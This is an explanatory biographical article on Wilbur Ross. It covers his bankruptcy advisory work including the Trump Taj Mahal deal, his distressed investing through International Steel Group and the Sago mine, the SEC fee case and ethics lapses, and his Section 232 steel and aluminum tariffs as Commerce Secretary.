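# Wilbur Ross: bankruptcy adviser, investor and US Commerce Secretary

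## Education and the Rothschild years: advising the creditors of bankrupt companies

Wilbur Louis Ross Jr. (born November 28, 1937, in Weehawken, New Jersey) is an American banker and investor who served as US Secretary of Commerce under President Donald Trump. Before that he spent 24 years at the investment bank Rothschild, where he worked mostly for people to whom bankrupt companies owed money, and then ran a firm that bought such companies. The main dates, most of them from the Miller Center's *Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. (2017-2021)*, are:

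- 1959 and 1961: a bachelor's degree from Yale, then an MBA from Harvard Business School.
- 1963 to 1976: jobs at two Wall Street firms, Wood Struthers and Faulkner, Dawkins & Sullivan.
- 1976 to 2000: Rothschild's New York office.
- 2000: founds the private equity firm WL Ross, which he sells in 2006 to the company now called Invesco.
- February 28, 2017 to January 20, 2021: Commerce Secretary, after a Senate vote of 72 to 27.
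- 2024: publishes a memoir, *Risks and Returns*.

A Commerce Secretary oversees a loose collection of agencies. Some investigate whether foreign producers sell goods in the US at unfairly low prices or with subsidies, and advise the president under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 on whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Other parts of the department run the census, forecast the weather, develop technical standards and grant patents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meet Wilbur Ross, who once bailed out Trump in Atlantic City*, published after Ross's nomination, trade was likely to take most of his attention because the department has wide latitude in judging when other countries break the rules.

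### First jobs

Ross studied English at Yale. His mentor at Harvard was Georges Doriot, a professor who had been an Army brigadier general in the Second World War and was one of the first American venture capitalists. Ross later credited Doriot with shaping his approach to reviving companies, according to a Bloomberg profile in IndustryWeek, *Ross Brings to Commerce Resume Spanning Profit and Politics* (2016).

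Ross joined Wood Struthers in 1963, where his job was to liquidate the portfolio of the firm's venture capital affiliate. He then moved to Faulkner, Dawkins & Sullivan, which sold stock research to institutions, and became president of its securities corporation at 29. His memoir is the main source for his work there. As an airline analyst, he used weekly takeoff and landing data to forecast the monthly earnings that carriers had to report to their regulator, a method that the CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2024) singles out as innovative.

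The memoir is also the only source for an early fight with the corporate raider Victor Posner, who had bought into one of the firm's clients, the truck equipment maker Peabody Galion. Ross and his chief executive sued to block the takeover and sent out subpoenas. Posner then offered to give up the takeover for 20% more than he had paid for his stake, and Ross accepted. The story appears in the Washington Examiner's review, *In his memoir, former Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross explains why...*. Much of Ross's later work followed the same pattern of making a threat in court and then agreeing on a price.

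### How Chapter 11 works

In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a trustee sells a failing American company's assets and distributes the cash. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts under the court's supervision. Bankers call this restructuring, which means changing what a troubled company owes and who owns it so that it can stay in business.

The case starts when the company files a petition, which halts most lawsuits and debt collection. Its managers normally stay in charge. Creditors file claims, which the law ranks for payment. Lenders with collateral, such as mortgage lenders, come first, up to the value of that collateral. The costs of the case and certain wages and taxes come next, followed by unsecured creditors such as suppliers and holders of ordinary bonds. Shareholders come last and often get nothing.

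The company then proposes a plan that sorts creditors into classes and sets out what each class will receive. Ross once explained the voting rule under oath, as a layman, in the New Jersey Casino Control Commission's *Consolidated Financial Stability Hearing of Trump Taj Mahal Associates* (1991). A class accepts the plan if more than half of the creditors who vote approve it and they hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted. Bonds whose owners do not vote do not count. The judge must still confirm the plan, and a creditor who voted no must get at least as much as a liquidation would have paid. If a class of unsecured creditors rejects the plan, the judge can generally overrule that class only if nobody ranking below it receives anything until it is paid in full.

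Creditors who are first in line to be paid can agree to leave something for those behind them. To see why they might, suppose a hotel owes $60 million to a bank with a mortgage and $100 million to unsecured bondholders.

| Invented outcome | Total value | Bank | Bondholders | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the hotel and sell it | 75 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Keep it open and fight the owner in court for a year | 120 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
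| Keep it open and make a deal with the owner | 130 | 60 | 64 | 6 |

Liquidation is plainly worst for the bondholders. The fight, which costs $10 million in this example, and the deal, which leaves the owner $6 million, are closer. If the fight cost only $5 million, the bondholders would get $65 million from it and should refuse the deal. Much of restructuring work is arguing about numbers like the cost of the fight.

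For most of his time at Rothschild, Ross was an adviser, usually on the creditors' side. A creditors' adviser tests the company's forecasts, estimates what the business would fetch as a going concern or in liquidation, negotiates for a larger share and gathers the votes. The company's own adviser draws up the reorganization plan and looks for new money. Both work for fees, while an investor owns the bonds or loans and takes the gain or loss.

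### The Trump Taj Mahal

The Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City opened on April 2, 1990. To pay for it, Trump's companies had sold $675 million of 14% bonds due in 1998 (First Bank National Association, *Proof of Claim of Indenture Trustee for Principal and Interest*). The interest was $94.5 million a year. Marvin Roffman, an analyst who had covered Atlantic City gambling since 1978, looked at the numbers before the opening and doubted that any casino could earn enough to cover that (WFAE, 2016).

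Roffman had a point. In 1991, its first full calendar year, the Trump Taj Mahal Casino Resort made about $96 million from operations before depreciation, according to its *Annual Report*. That would just have covered the original bond interest and left almost nothing for the other creditors. A bank had lent about $45 million for furniture and equipment, the subcontractors who built the casino held a note for $35.5 million, and Trump had lent $25 million. In November 1990 the casino missed a half-yearly interest payment to the bondholders.

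In his memoir, Ross says he flew to Atlantic City by helicopter for the talks and rode through crowds that pressed against Trump's limousine. Trump opened by saying that the bondholders would be lucky to get 25% of what they were owed. Ross asked for all of it, plus interest and new management. Trump replied that he had a casino license and they did not, so they would end up with an empty building. Ross answered that the bondholders could go after Trump's personal assets because he was managing partner of the partnership behind the bonds. The memoir, as retold by the Washington Examiner, is the only source for this exchange. Hilary Rosenberg's book *The Vulture Investors*, which the Los Angeles Times drew on, also describes the crowds.

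The two sides announced a settlement that November and refined it the following April, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump Castle Admits Gaming Law Violation* reported. For each $1,000 of old bonds, a holder got $1,070 of new ones due in 1999. The extra $70 was the missed November payment, which the casino made in new bonds instead of cash, according to a tax opinion by its lawyers, Willkie Farr & Gallagher (1991). The interest rate fell to 11.35%, of which the casino had to pay 9.375% in cash and could pay some of the rest in further bonds. A holder who had been due $140 a year in cash would now get at least $100 or so in cash, plus about $21 in cash or bonds. In return, the bondholders received about half of the casino's ownership.

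The bondholders seem to have ended up with much more than their old bonds had been worth on the market. Time's *Trump Trips Up*, published in 1991 before the bankruptcy filing, put the old bonds at about 50 cents on the dollar. After the deal took effect, the casino valued the new bonds in its accounts, partly from their trading price, at roughly $525 million, or 78 cents for each dollar originally lent. This comparison gives only a rough measure of the gain, because the two figures come from different methods and different months.

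The bondholders did not recover everything they were owed. According to the Washington Examiner's summary of Ross's memoir, they held $800 million of bonds, received full value and interest, and took 49% of the company to Trump's 51%. The Trump Taj Mahal Casino Resort accounts, which were filed at the time and are a better guide to the deal's terms, list $675 million of bonds, a lower interest rate and an even split of the company. The bondholders received "full value" only in the face amount of their bonds. According to the same review, Trump defaulted without making a single payment, but the casino paid $50.6 million in interest during 1990, far more than its other loans could explain.

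Trump gave up half the casino, and he and his companies canceled $48.7 million that it owed them. He kept control of the casino and a contract to promote it. The contract cost the casino $924,000 in 1991.

Some bondholders were angry. According to Rosenberg, one asked when Ross presented the plan, "Why did we make a deal with him?" Ross answered that "the Trump name is still very much an asset". He had seen the crowds and thought they came for Trump. Creditors who threw Trump out would also have needed their own licensed operator, because New Jersey did not let a casino license pass to a new owner. Trump's threat of an empty building was probably exaggerated, because if the state refused to renew a license, the law required it to appoint a conservator to take possession of the business.

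Carl Icahn, the financier who was the largest bondholder, insisted that Trump meet strict financial targets within about a year or hand control to the creditors, Time reported. If Trump met them and paid the interest promptly, his stake would rise back to 80%. Icahn's reasons are less well documented than his terms, but the terms suggest he was testing Trump more than trusting him.

Ross testified about this to New Jersey's casino regulators on June 17, 1991, and the transcript clarifies the timing of his work and his role, which later accounts have muddled. The Miller Center dates his work on Trump's casinos to the 1980s, but the Taj had not opened by then. Ross was there as an adviser, not as an owner of bonds. He confirmed under oath that he was a senior partner at Rothschild, the financial adviser to the bondholders' steering committee. He named Icahn as the holder of 22.22% of the issue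 and mentioned no holding of his own. He once said "our 675 million in bonds", but that was the entire issue, which by his count belonged to at least 150 holders.

By the day of the testimony, the bank counting the ballots had processed $288.8 million of bonds in favor and $20,000 against. Icahn had not voted. If he had voted his $150 million against the plan then, yes votes would have made up 65.8% of the amount voting, just short of the required two-thirds. But holders of another $118.5 million had told Rothschild that their yes votes were in the mail, and with those counted, Icahn could no longer have blocked the plan alone. Steven Perskie, who chaired the commission, was not satisfied with promised votes. He wanted 67% of the bonds "signed, sealed and delivered", a stricter test than the one in bankruptcy law, which is based only on votes cast.

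Three days later the regulators voted 5 to 0 to let Trump keep operating the Taj, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump Will Keep Control of 2 Casinos* (1991). The casino filed for Chapter 11 on July 16 in a prepackaged bankruptcy, meaning that its creditors had already approved the plan. The judge confirmed the plan on August 28, and it took effect on October 4, 80 days after the filing.

The builders had a harder time. After the opening, Trump owed $70 million to 253 contractors, according to the Fulton Sun, and some were still bitter 25 years later. In August 1991 the casino settled the subcontractors' $35.5 million note with bonds that had cost it about $15.7 million.

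The Taj stayed open for another quarter of a century, but its finances were unstable. Trump folded his Atlantic City casinos into a public company, which went bankrupt in 2004. The bankruptcy plan cut his stake from 47% to 27%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trumped by Creditors, ‘The Donald’ Files Bankruptcy Plan*. After another bankruptcy, the judge chose the bondholders' plan over a rival offer from Icahn. The bondholders' plan reduced the debt by $1.4 billion and gave Trump up to 10% of the company, according to GlobeSt's *Trump Bests Icahn in AC* (2010). Icahn got the casino in a later bankruptcy, through loans he held. His company closed it on October 10, 2016, according to an editor's note to New Jersey Monthly's *Donald in Wonderland* (1990).

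The 1991 deal was not to blame for all of that, since much of the later debt came from later borrowing. But the deal had raised the principal the casino owed on its bonds from $675 million to $729 million. It gave the casino time by lowering the cash interest, and it depended on the casino's earnings growing enough to cover its debts.

### Texaco, Drexel and the airlines

By the late 1990s Ross had worked on eight of the 25 largest bankruptcies on record, by Euromoney's count, though it is not always clear which party he was working for.

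The clearest case of Ross advising creditors is Drexel Burnham Lambert, the investment bank that built the junk bond market. According to a profile in Euromoney, he worked for investors with claims on what was left of the bank. The same profile lists the oil company Texaco and the airline TWA among the troubled companies he advised directly. That classification is a little uncertain, because *Wilbur Ross builds from the bottom up*, a later Euromoney profile by Roy, describes him as advising TWA's creditors and shareholders.

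It is uncertain whom Ross represented in the Eastern Air Lines and Pan Am cases. The best clue is an anecdote whose only source is the memoir. As Alkon (2024) retells it in *Wilbur Ross on power and profit*, the airline executive Martin Shugrue told Ross that a man with degrees from Yale and Harvard should find better clients than stewardesses and Teamsters. That suggests Ross was working for employees or their unions. But the retelling does not name the airline, and Shugrue ran both Eastern, as its court-appointed trustee, and a later carrier that used the Pan Am name.

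In all these cases, other people owned the claims and Rothschild collected a fee. In 1997 Ross set up a private equity fund inside the bank, and three years later he left to buy bankrupt companies himself.

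## WL Ross: buying bankrupt companies, and the holdings he took into office

The fund Ross set up at Rothschild in November 1997 had $200 million and returned 15.2% in its first year. In April 2000 he founded WL Ross and raised $440 million or $450 million (accounts differ) to buy the fund from the bank and make further investments. He kept running the firm after the fund manager Amvescap, now Invesco, bought it in 2006, and he still owned Invesco shares when Trump nominated him.

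### How distressed investing works

Distressed investing means buying the debt or assets of failing companies cheaply, to take control of the companies or sell later at a profit. Unlike Ross's earlier advisory work, it puts money at risk.

One way to invest in a bankrupt company is to buy its debt. Suppose the company has $500 million of bonds trading at 30 cents on the dollar. An investor can buy $170 million of them for $51 million. That is 34% of the issue, just enough to block a plan under Chapter 11's two-thirds rule. If the plan exchanges the bonds for all the company's shares and the company is worth $300 million, the investor's stake is worth $102 million, twice what it cost. If the company is worth only $100 million, the stake is worth $34 million and the investor has lost a third of the money.

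The other way is to buy the factories without buying the company. A bankruptcy court can sell assets free of most of the old owner's debts, and the creditors then share the proceeds. The buyer gets a mill without having to repay the old owner's bonds, and often without having to keep its promises to retired workers. Ross used this method to build a steel company.

### International Steel Group

Ross said he had expected trouble in the steel industry from 1998 and had studied every company in it to judge which would fail and which could recover. According to Buyouts' *Deals of the Year*, this research filled 50 file cabinets and led him to LTV, a Cleveland steelmaker that had entered Chapter 11 in December 2000 and stopped making steel a year later.

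In February 2002 WL Ross agreed to pay $125 million in cash for LTV's steelmaking assets and to take on $200 million of liabilities, CNN/Money's *LTV Steel assets sold* (2002) reported. The new owner was International Steel Group (ISG), which Ross formed with other investors. They put in $175 million of equity, and lenders added a $200 million credit line, according to Ross in Recycling Today's *ISG completes acquisition of LTV*.

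Some accounts put the price at $11 per ton of capacity, when other steelmakers were trading at about $200. The $11 can't refer to the whole $325 million, which would imply almost 30 million tons, more than a quarter of American steel output at the time. It probably covers only the mills, since it fits better with an $85 million part of the price that Buyouts mentions, which would imply 7.7 million tons. At that capacity, the full price was about $42 a ton, still very cheap.

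A few weeks after the agreement, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel. ISG restarted the mills and went on buying. The table's first three rows come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Timeline* (2005). The last row is roughly what remains after subtracting them from the total in the newspaper's main article, *A reversal of FORTUNE* (2005).

| Company | ISG bought it | Pension shortfall passed to the government | People covered |
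| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTV | April 2002 | $1.8 billion | 78,000 |
| Acme Steel | October 2002 | $128 million | 3,800 |
| Bethlehem Steel | May 2003 | $3.7 billion | 95,000 |
| Georgetown Steel and Weirton Steel | by mid-2004 | about $0.8 billion | about 13,000 |

The shortfall went to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal agency that insures private pensions. By 2005 the agency had a $23 billion deficit, more than a quarter of it from these five companies.

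In April 2005 Mittal Steel bought ISG for about $4.5 billion, or $42 a share, half in cash and half in stock. Estimates of the investors' return vary because sources disagree about what the investors paid. J.P. Morgan analysts, quoted in Buyouts' *W.L. Ross Gets Steel Grip On ISG Returns*, put the cost at about $3 a share, which makes the return 14 times the investment. The Philadelphia Inquirer put the cost at $4.50 a share, which makes it a little over nine times.

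The newspaper also reported that Ross himself made $260 million on a stake of $31 million. The $3 million stake given in other accounts appears to be a mistake, because it would have had to grow almost 90 times to earn that much. A $31 million stake would have grown about 9.4 times, which is consistent with the $4.50 share price.

### Where the gain came from

The share of the investors' gain that came from higher steel prices can't be calculated exactly, but the dates allow a rough estimate. ISG first sold shares to the public in late 2003, at $28. Investors had paid $4.50 a share, so by then they had made $23.50 of their eventual $37.50 gain per share, or about 63%. The rest came in 2004, when Chinese demand and a weak dollar pushed up steel prices and ISG earned $1 billion. Ross told the Inquirer that the plants had become highly profitable much sooner than he expected, partly because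 of those prices.

The tariffs mattered less to ISG than their timing suggests. They protected the mills from imports during the restart and may have made it easier to sell shares, but Bush lifted them in December 2003, before ISG's best year.

Dropping the retirees' benefits saved $300 million to $350 million a year, which was about a third of the 2004 profit and could have been all of the profit in an ordinary year. Retirees had added an estimated $40 to the cost of each ton LTV made, according to Smart Business' *Man of steel*. Bethlehem had six retirees for every active worker and owed them more than $5 billion. A buyer who had to take on that debt would probably have offered nothing for the mills, so the low purchase price and the dropped obligations can't be counted as fully separate sources of profit.

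Ross gave more credit to how he ran the plants. "It's wrong to think it's just the pension or the health," he told the Inquirer. He removed layers of management, cut hundreds of union jobs he considered redundant, outsourced work such as cleaning and tied pay to output and profit. Part of the profit came from tax benefits he acquired with the money-losing companies. The changes in the mills and the loss of pension and health benefits probably made ISG viable, and the steel boom then made it hugely profitable.

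### What workers and retirees got

The people still working did fairly well. The United Steelworkers negotiated a cheaper contract that let ISG rehire many union members and included a new pension plan and health coverage. Some workers earned $80,000 to $90,000 in 2004, including incentive pay. David McCall, who negotiated for the union in Ohio, called it "a good deal for us". The Inquirer reports Ross's claim to have saved a dozen mills and 15,000 jobs.

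Retirees bore most of the cost. The PBGC paid the great majority of pensions in full because they fell within its limits, but retirees lost their company medical benefits. George Barrage, who had retired early from a Bethlehem plant in Pennsylvania, said his severance and pension had fallen by 40%. He was 62, too young for Medicare, and his family was paying more than $1,000 a month for health insurance.

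ISG later put $185 million into a prescription drug fund for retired union members, which Ross said he had no legal duty to do. That was a little over 1% of the $15 billion in retiree obligations that, by his own estimate, had come off the companies' books. White-collar retirees from Bethlehem had no union to bargain for them. About 28,000 retirees and spouses claimed $680 million in lost benefits, or about $24,000 each, and received $131 each in January 2005.

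Ross said in his defense that the old owners had cut the benefits in bankruptcy court before he bought anything, and that the mills would have closed if he hadn't bought them. Both points are largely right. LTV's mills were already shut, and McCall agreed that the union's retirees had "no expectation" of keeping their benefits.

Ross still played a part, despite the timing. If the only serious bidder wants a company without its obligations, the seller has a strong reason to get rid of them. The PBGC at first objected to the Bethlehem sale, but in April 2003 it agreed to withdraw the objection and release its claims in return for a promissory note from ISG and possibly some ISG stock (*Settlement Agreement between International Steel Group Inc. and Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation*, Justia, 2003). Ross also told the Inquirer that he had urged LTV's managers to cut retiree medical benefits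 during an earlier bankruptcy in the 1980s. They refused.

Ross called it "a disgrace" that someone could work 30 years for a company and lose health care when it failed, and he thought the government should do more. He objected to the American system of tying health care to employers, which left American steelmakers paying for it when foreign ones did not have to.

### Coal and the Sago mine

In 2004 a group led by Ross bought Horizon Natural Resources, a bankrupt coal company that had shed its retirees' medical benefits in court. The company became the core of International Coal Group (ICG). The steelworkers' union had made a deal with Ross, but the United Mine Workers of America protested this reorganization because of its effects on health care and pensions.

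On January 2, 2006, an explosion at ICG's Sago mine in West Virginia led to the deaths of 12 miners. Federal inspectors had cited the mine for 208 safety violations during 2005, 21 of them for a build-up of toxic gases. The roof had collapsed 12 times that year. Miners and their families accused Ross of ignoring the violations, and he defended the company's management of the mine.

The citations are stronger evidence about the mine than about Ross. He announced the purchase of the mine's owner in March 2005, but ICG did not complete it until that November, so most of the violations came before ICG had formal control. Still, a buyer who studies companies as closely as Ross said he did could have read the inspection record.

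Investigators concluded that lightning had probably ignited methane in a sealed-off part of the mine, but the union disputed the lightning theory. The blast destroyed the seals, which are meant to protect miners if gas behind them explodes, and carbon monoxide spread to where the men were working.

The investment itself paid off. Arch Coal bought ICG in 2011 for $3.4 billion.

Ross used the same approach in textiles and auto parts. He bought Burlington Industries for $620 million, outbidding Warren Buffett, and combined it with Cone Mills in 2004 to form International Textile Group. That company later absorbed an airbag fabric maker that Ross also controlled. Shareholders sued, saying he had breached his duty to them in the merger, and he paid $81 million to settle in 2014. In auto parts, WL Ross and funds managed by Franklin Templeton formed International Automotive Components in 2006, largely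 from businesses that Lear and Collins & Aikman gave up.

### Fees, former colleagues and a missing fortune

WL Ross earned money from its investors through the management fee its funds paid and the transaction fees that companies owned by the funds sometimes paid for advice. The fund agreements required WL Ross to lower the management fee by a set percentage of the transaction fees.

The dispute was over companies that the funds owned together with outside co-investors. Suppose the funds owned 60% of such a company, it paid WL Ross $1 million, and the agreed reduction was 80%. If the whole payment counted, the funds' management fee would fall by $800,000. WL Ross counted only the funds' 60%, so the fee would fall by $480,000 and the firm would keep the other $320,000. The agreements were ambiguous about which method applied, but the firm did not tell its investors which it had chosen.

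The Securities and Exchange Commission found that this had brought the firm about $10.4 million in extra management fees between 2001 and 2011, according to its summary of the August 2016 order (SEC (2016)). WL Ross reviewed its method during an SEC examination in 2014, reported the problem and repaid about $11.8 million including interest. It also agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

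The SEC's account of the case concerns undisclosed fees. Mother Jones (2016) emphasized that the firm had broken a law against practices that operate "as a fraud or deceit" on clients. That phrase comes from the law itself, and regulators can enforce the provision without proving that anyone meant to deceive. A spokeswoman for the firm, quoted in Buyouts' *WL Ross to pay $2.3 mln civil penalty*, said the settlement reflected "a proactive approach to handling the matter".

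In August 2018, Forbes published broader accusations from former partners and employees, who claimed that Ross had wrongly taken money from them and others. The magazine put the total at about $120 million. Five former employees and investors also said the firm had charged fees on money it had already lost, including on one nearly worthless investment. Ross replied that the SEC had never brought an enforcement action against him, which was true of him personally because the 2016 case was against his firm. The $120 million combines very different kinds of disputes, and no court found that he had stolen that amount.

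Forbes had estimated Ross's fortune at $2.5 billion, but his government disclosure showed less than $700 million. Ross told the magazine that he had moved more than $2 billion into family trusts between the election and his nomination. The Commerce Department then said that no major transfer had taken place in that period. Forbes concluded that the missing $2 billion had never existed and cut its estimate to $600 million.

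### What he agreed to sell, and what he kept

Officials have a conflict of interest when their decisions could affect their own money. Federal criminal law bars them from taking a substantial part in a specific matter in which they, their spouse or their minor children have a financial interest. They can avoid a conflict by selling or giving up the assets (divestiture) or by staying out of decisions that affect those assets (recusal).

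In his ethics agreement, Ross promised to sell his stocks by the end of May 2017. The agreement let him keep certain other investments if he stayed out of matters that affected them.

The investments he kept included an interest in Navigator, a gas shipping company in which WL Ross had been the largest investor. In November 2017 journalists published the Paradise Papers, a leak of files mostly from an offshore law firm. The journalists reported that Navigator did business with Sibur, a Russian petrochemical company whose owners included people close to President Vladimir Putin. Ross answered that Sibur was not under US sanctions and that he had done nothing improper. He had disclosed his interest in Navigator, but the disclosure gave the public little information about the company's customers.

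Ross stated in writing in November 2017 that he had divested everything he had agreed to, but he still held Invesco stock originally worth between $10 million and $50 million. He sold it in December, after it had gained between $1.2 million and $6 million since the May deadline. He said he "mistakenly believed" that he had already sold all of it.

In June 2018 Forbes reported that he had put some holdings, including stakes in companies part-owned by the Chinese government, into a trust for family members instead of selling them. The criminal law does not count the interests of adult children, so an official can comply with it through such a trust while the money stays in the family.

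Ross had also sold at least five stocks short while in office. A short seller usually borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Ross shorted Navigator at the end of October 2017, after a reporter contacted him about the Paradise Papers but before the story came out. He said he used the short sales to dispose of shares he had discovered he still owned, and that the reporter had asked about his personal finances, not about inside information on Navigator.

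His explanation makes mechanical sense. Someone who owns 1,000 shares and shorts another 1,000 neither gains nor loses when the price moves, and can close the position by handing over the shares they own. But taking this position before bad news still avoids a loss, so his explanation does not fully answer the question about timing.

In July 2018 the head of the Office of Government Ethics, which reviews officials' disclosures, warned Ross of the "potential for a serious criminal violation". Ross acknowledged "inadvertent errors" and said he would sell all his remaining stock. In February 2019 the office refused to certify his latest disclosure because he had reported selling bank shares that he still held. Ross again said he had believed the sale had gone through. The holding was small, but he had made the same kind of mistake several times under an agreement he had signed two years earlier.

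In December 2020, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that Ross had violated ethics rules meant to protect public trust in government, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Wilbur Ross Violated Ethics Rules, Multi-Year Investigation of CLC Complaint Finds*. The watchdog group was describing the outcome of its own 115-page complaint, filed more than two years earlier. Even so, in its headline the group accused Ross of breaking ethics rules, not of committing a crime, and prosecutors never charged him.

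American Oversight, another watchdog, wrote in *Wilbur Ross's Web of Financial Conflicts* that his disclosures were so complex that it was difficult to tell how well he had complied. There is good evidence that he sold holdings late and signed inaccurate statements, but much weaker evidence that he made any decision as secretary to enrich himself.

### Back in business

Ross returned to investing soon after he left office. In March 2021 he raised $345 million for Ross Acquisition Corp II, a shell company formed to sell shares to the public and then merge with a private business. A planned merger with a drug developer fell through. In 2025 the company, by then called BPGC Acquisition Corp, agreed to merge with iRocket, a startup developing reusable rockets, and Ross joined iRocket's board.

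## Commerce Secretary: steel tariffs and the census citizenship question

Trump announced on November 30, 2016, that he would nominate Ross as Commerce Secretary. The Senate confirmed him by 72 votes to 27 on February 27, 2017, and he took the oath the next day. At 79, he was the oldest person to join a Cabinet for the first time. He called himself "pro-sensible trade", by which he meant opening American markets to countries that followed the rules and punishing those that did not.

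The two biggest legal fights of his term were about the reasons he gave for his decisions. He told the president that steel imports, many of them from Canada and other allies, threatened national security, and judges declined to second-guess him. The Supreme Court did not believe his reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, although it sounded more ordinary than his reason for the tariffs.

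The difference is partly due to who made the final decision. Judges review agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires officials to explain their decisions rationally. The act covered Ross's decision to add the census question, but it does not cover the president, who has the last word on Section 232 tariffs.

### How Section 232 works

A Section 232 case has four steps:

1. The Secretary opens an investigation, either on his own initiative or because another agency or an interested company asks. He must consult the Defense Secretary. Ross opened the steel case himself on April 19, 2017, and his department heard 37 witnesses and received 201 written comments.
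2. Within 270 days, the Secretary reports whether the imports "threaten to impair the national security". Ross took 267 days.
3. In the same report he recommends what to do, which can be nothing.
4. The president has 90 days to accept or reject the finding. If he accepts it, he chooses the remedy and does not have to follow the Secretary's advice.

Two other trade laws set different conditions for tariffs. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative investigates unfair conduct by foreign governments. Trump used it in July 2026 to impose tariffs on 60 countries over forced labor (Datoc, 2026, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*). Section 201 of the same act requires no misconduct, but the independent International Trade Commission must find that a rise in imports has seriously injured an American industry, and the relief is temporary.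 Bush used it for his 2002 steel tariffs. Section 232 requires neither unfair conduct nor an independent finding of injury, and its tariffs have no expiry date.

### The argument for the tariffs

Ross's reasoning appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publication of a Report on the Effect of Imports of Steel* (2020), the official printing of the January 2018 report. It had five premises:

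1. National security covers more than defense. It includes industries "critical to minimum operations of the economy and government", such as power, water and transport. Section 232 contains no definition of national security, but it does tell the Secretary to consider whether imports are weakening the economy.
2. Those industries use a lot of steel, about 54 million metric tons a year on the latest data available (from 2007), and the country needs its own mills to supply them.
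3. Imports were hurting the mills. They met about a third of American demand in 2017. Since 2000, six of the furnace plants that make steel from raw materials had closed and four more stood idle. Employment had fallen by 35%.
4. The pressure would not ease by itself, because the world could make 737 million tons more steel a year than it used.
5. Further closures could leave the US short of steel in an emergency. The law asks only about a threat, so Ross did not have to show that the harm had already happened.

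Ross added that mills must run at 80% of capacity or more to earn enough to keep investing, but they were running at 72.3%. To close the gap, he proposed cutting imports by 13.3 million tons. His department's economic model predicted that this would raise American production by 8.7 million tons. Lower exports and lower steel use by American customers would account for the other 4.6 million tons, which implied that the cuts would hurt companies that buy steel.

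The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. American mills made about 82 million tons of steel in 2017, roughly 50% more than the critical industries needed, though the two figures measure slightly different things. There was no shortage yet, so the case for tariffs depended on how likely further closures were.

The aluminum report used the same reasoning, starting from the fact that smelters were running at 48% of capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) listed three options for each metal.

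| Option | Steel | Aluminum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tariff on every country | at least 24% | at least 7.7% |
| Tariff on selected countries, with all others capped at their 2017 exports to the US | at least 53% on 12 countries, including China, Russia, Brazil and South Korea | 23.6% on China, Hong Kong, Russia, Venezuela and Vietnam |
| Quota on every country, as a share of 2017 exports to the US | 63% | 86.7% |

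On March 8, 2018, Trump set tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum from most countries, slightly higher than the general rates Ross had suggested.

### Imports from allies

Canada is the hardest case for Ross's argument because it is a neighboring military ally and the largest foreign supplier of both steel and aluminum. In 2001 the Commerce Department investigated imports of iron ore and semi-finished steel under the same law and recommended no action, partly because they came from reliable countries.

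Ross rejected that reasoning. He wrote that Congress had told the Secretary to look at the damage imports do to domestic industries and had not told him to ask where they came from. He also pointed out that the neighboring section of the 1962 law singled out communist countries and Section 232 did not. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it is less convincing as an account of the danger imports pose, because a country short of steel in a war would presumably want Canadian mills to be producing it.

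In the Defense Department's *Response to Steel and Aluminum Policy Recommendations*, the Defense Secretary agreed with Ross that imports "based on unfair trading practices" impaired national security. But the military needed only about 3% of American production of each metal, and he did not think the imports stopped it from getting that. He worried about the effect on allies and preferred targeted tariffs to global ones. Canada was not on either of Ross's target lists.

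Ross had a partial answer to the 3% figure, which was that the aluminum smelters couldn't survive on military orders without commercial customers. The military had only one American supplier left for the high-quality alloy used in its aircraft.

Trump exempted Canada at first but extended the tariffs to it on June 1, 2018. Canada responded with tariffs on C$16.6 billion of American goods, and both countries lifted their tariffs in May 2019. Ross had dismissed worries about allies and prices, calling the tariffs "blips on the radar screen".

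Importers sued and mostly lost. Their broadest argument was that Congress had given the president too much power. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, rejected it in 2020, relying on a 1976 Supreme Court decision about oil imports. In *USP Holdings v. United States* (2022), importers challenged Ross's report directly, arguing that a threat had to be imminent. The same court disagreed and declined to apply the usual test of whether an agency's reasoning was arbitrary. But a World Trade Organization panel found in December 2022 that the tariffs broke trade rules and that the exception for security emergencies did not excuse them. The US government rejected the ruling and kept the tariffs.

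### What the tariffs did

By July 2019 the steel industry had passed Ross's target of 80% capacity use, according to *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*. It had averaged 81.8% so far that year, up from 74% in 2017. At least 30 companies had announced steel investments, worth an estimated $10 billion. Capacity use at aluminum smelters had risen from 40% in 2017 to about 49% in 2018, still far short of 80%.

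Ross was also running a system of tariff exemptions for products that American mills could not supply. Companies had filed nearly 109,000 requests, and his department had granted 71% of the posted requests it had decided. The exemptions probably spared some manufacturers a pointless cost, but companies had to apply to the government to avoid tariffs on steel that nobody in the country made.

The before-and-after comparison does not show how much of the recovery the tariffs caused. By Ross's own figures, capacity use had already reached 77.4% in the same months of 2018, and the tariffs were in force for only some of them. Economists have tried to separate the tariffs from everything else:

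- Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, compared manufacturing industries that were more and less exposed to all the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019, including those on Chinese goods. In their 2019 paper, moving from a lightly exposed industry (the 25th percentile) to a heavily exposed one (the 75th) went with a 1.4% fall in employment. Protection from imports added about 0.3%, but costlier materials took away 1.1% and foreign retaliation 0.7%. The same move went with factory prices about 4% higher.
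- The US International Trade Commission modeled the metal tariffs for 2018 to 2021 in a 2023 report to Congress. It estimated that they cut imports of the affected steel by 24% and raised the average price of steel in the US by 2.4% and its production by about 2%. In 2021 metal producers' output was a little over $2 billion higher as a result, and output in the industries that buy metal was about $3.5 billion lower.
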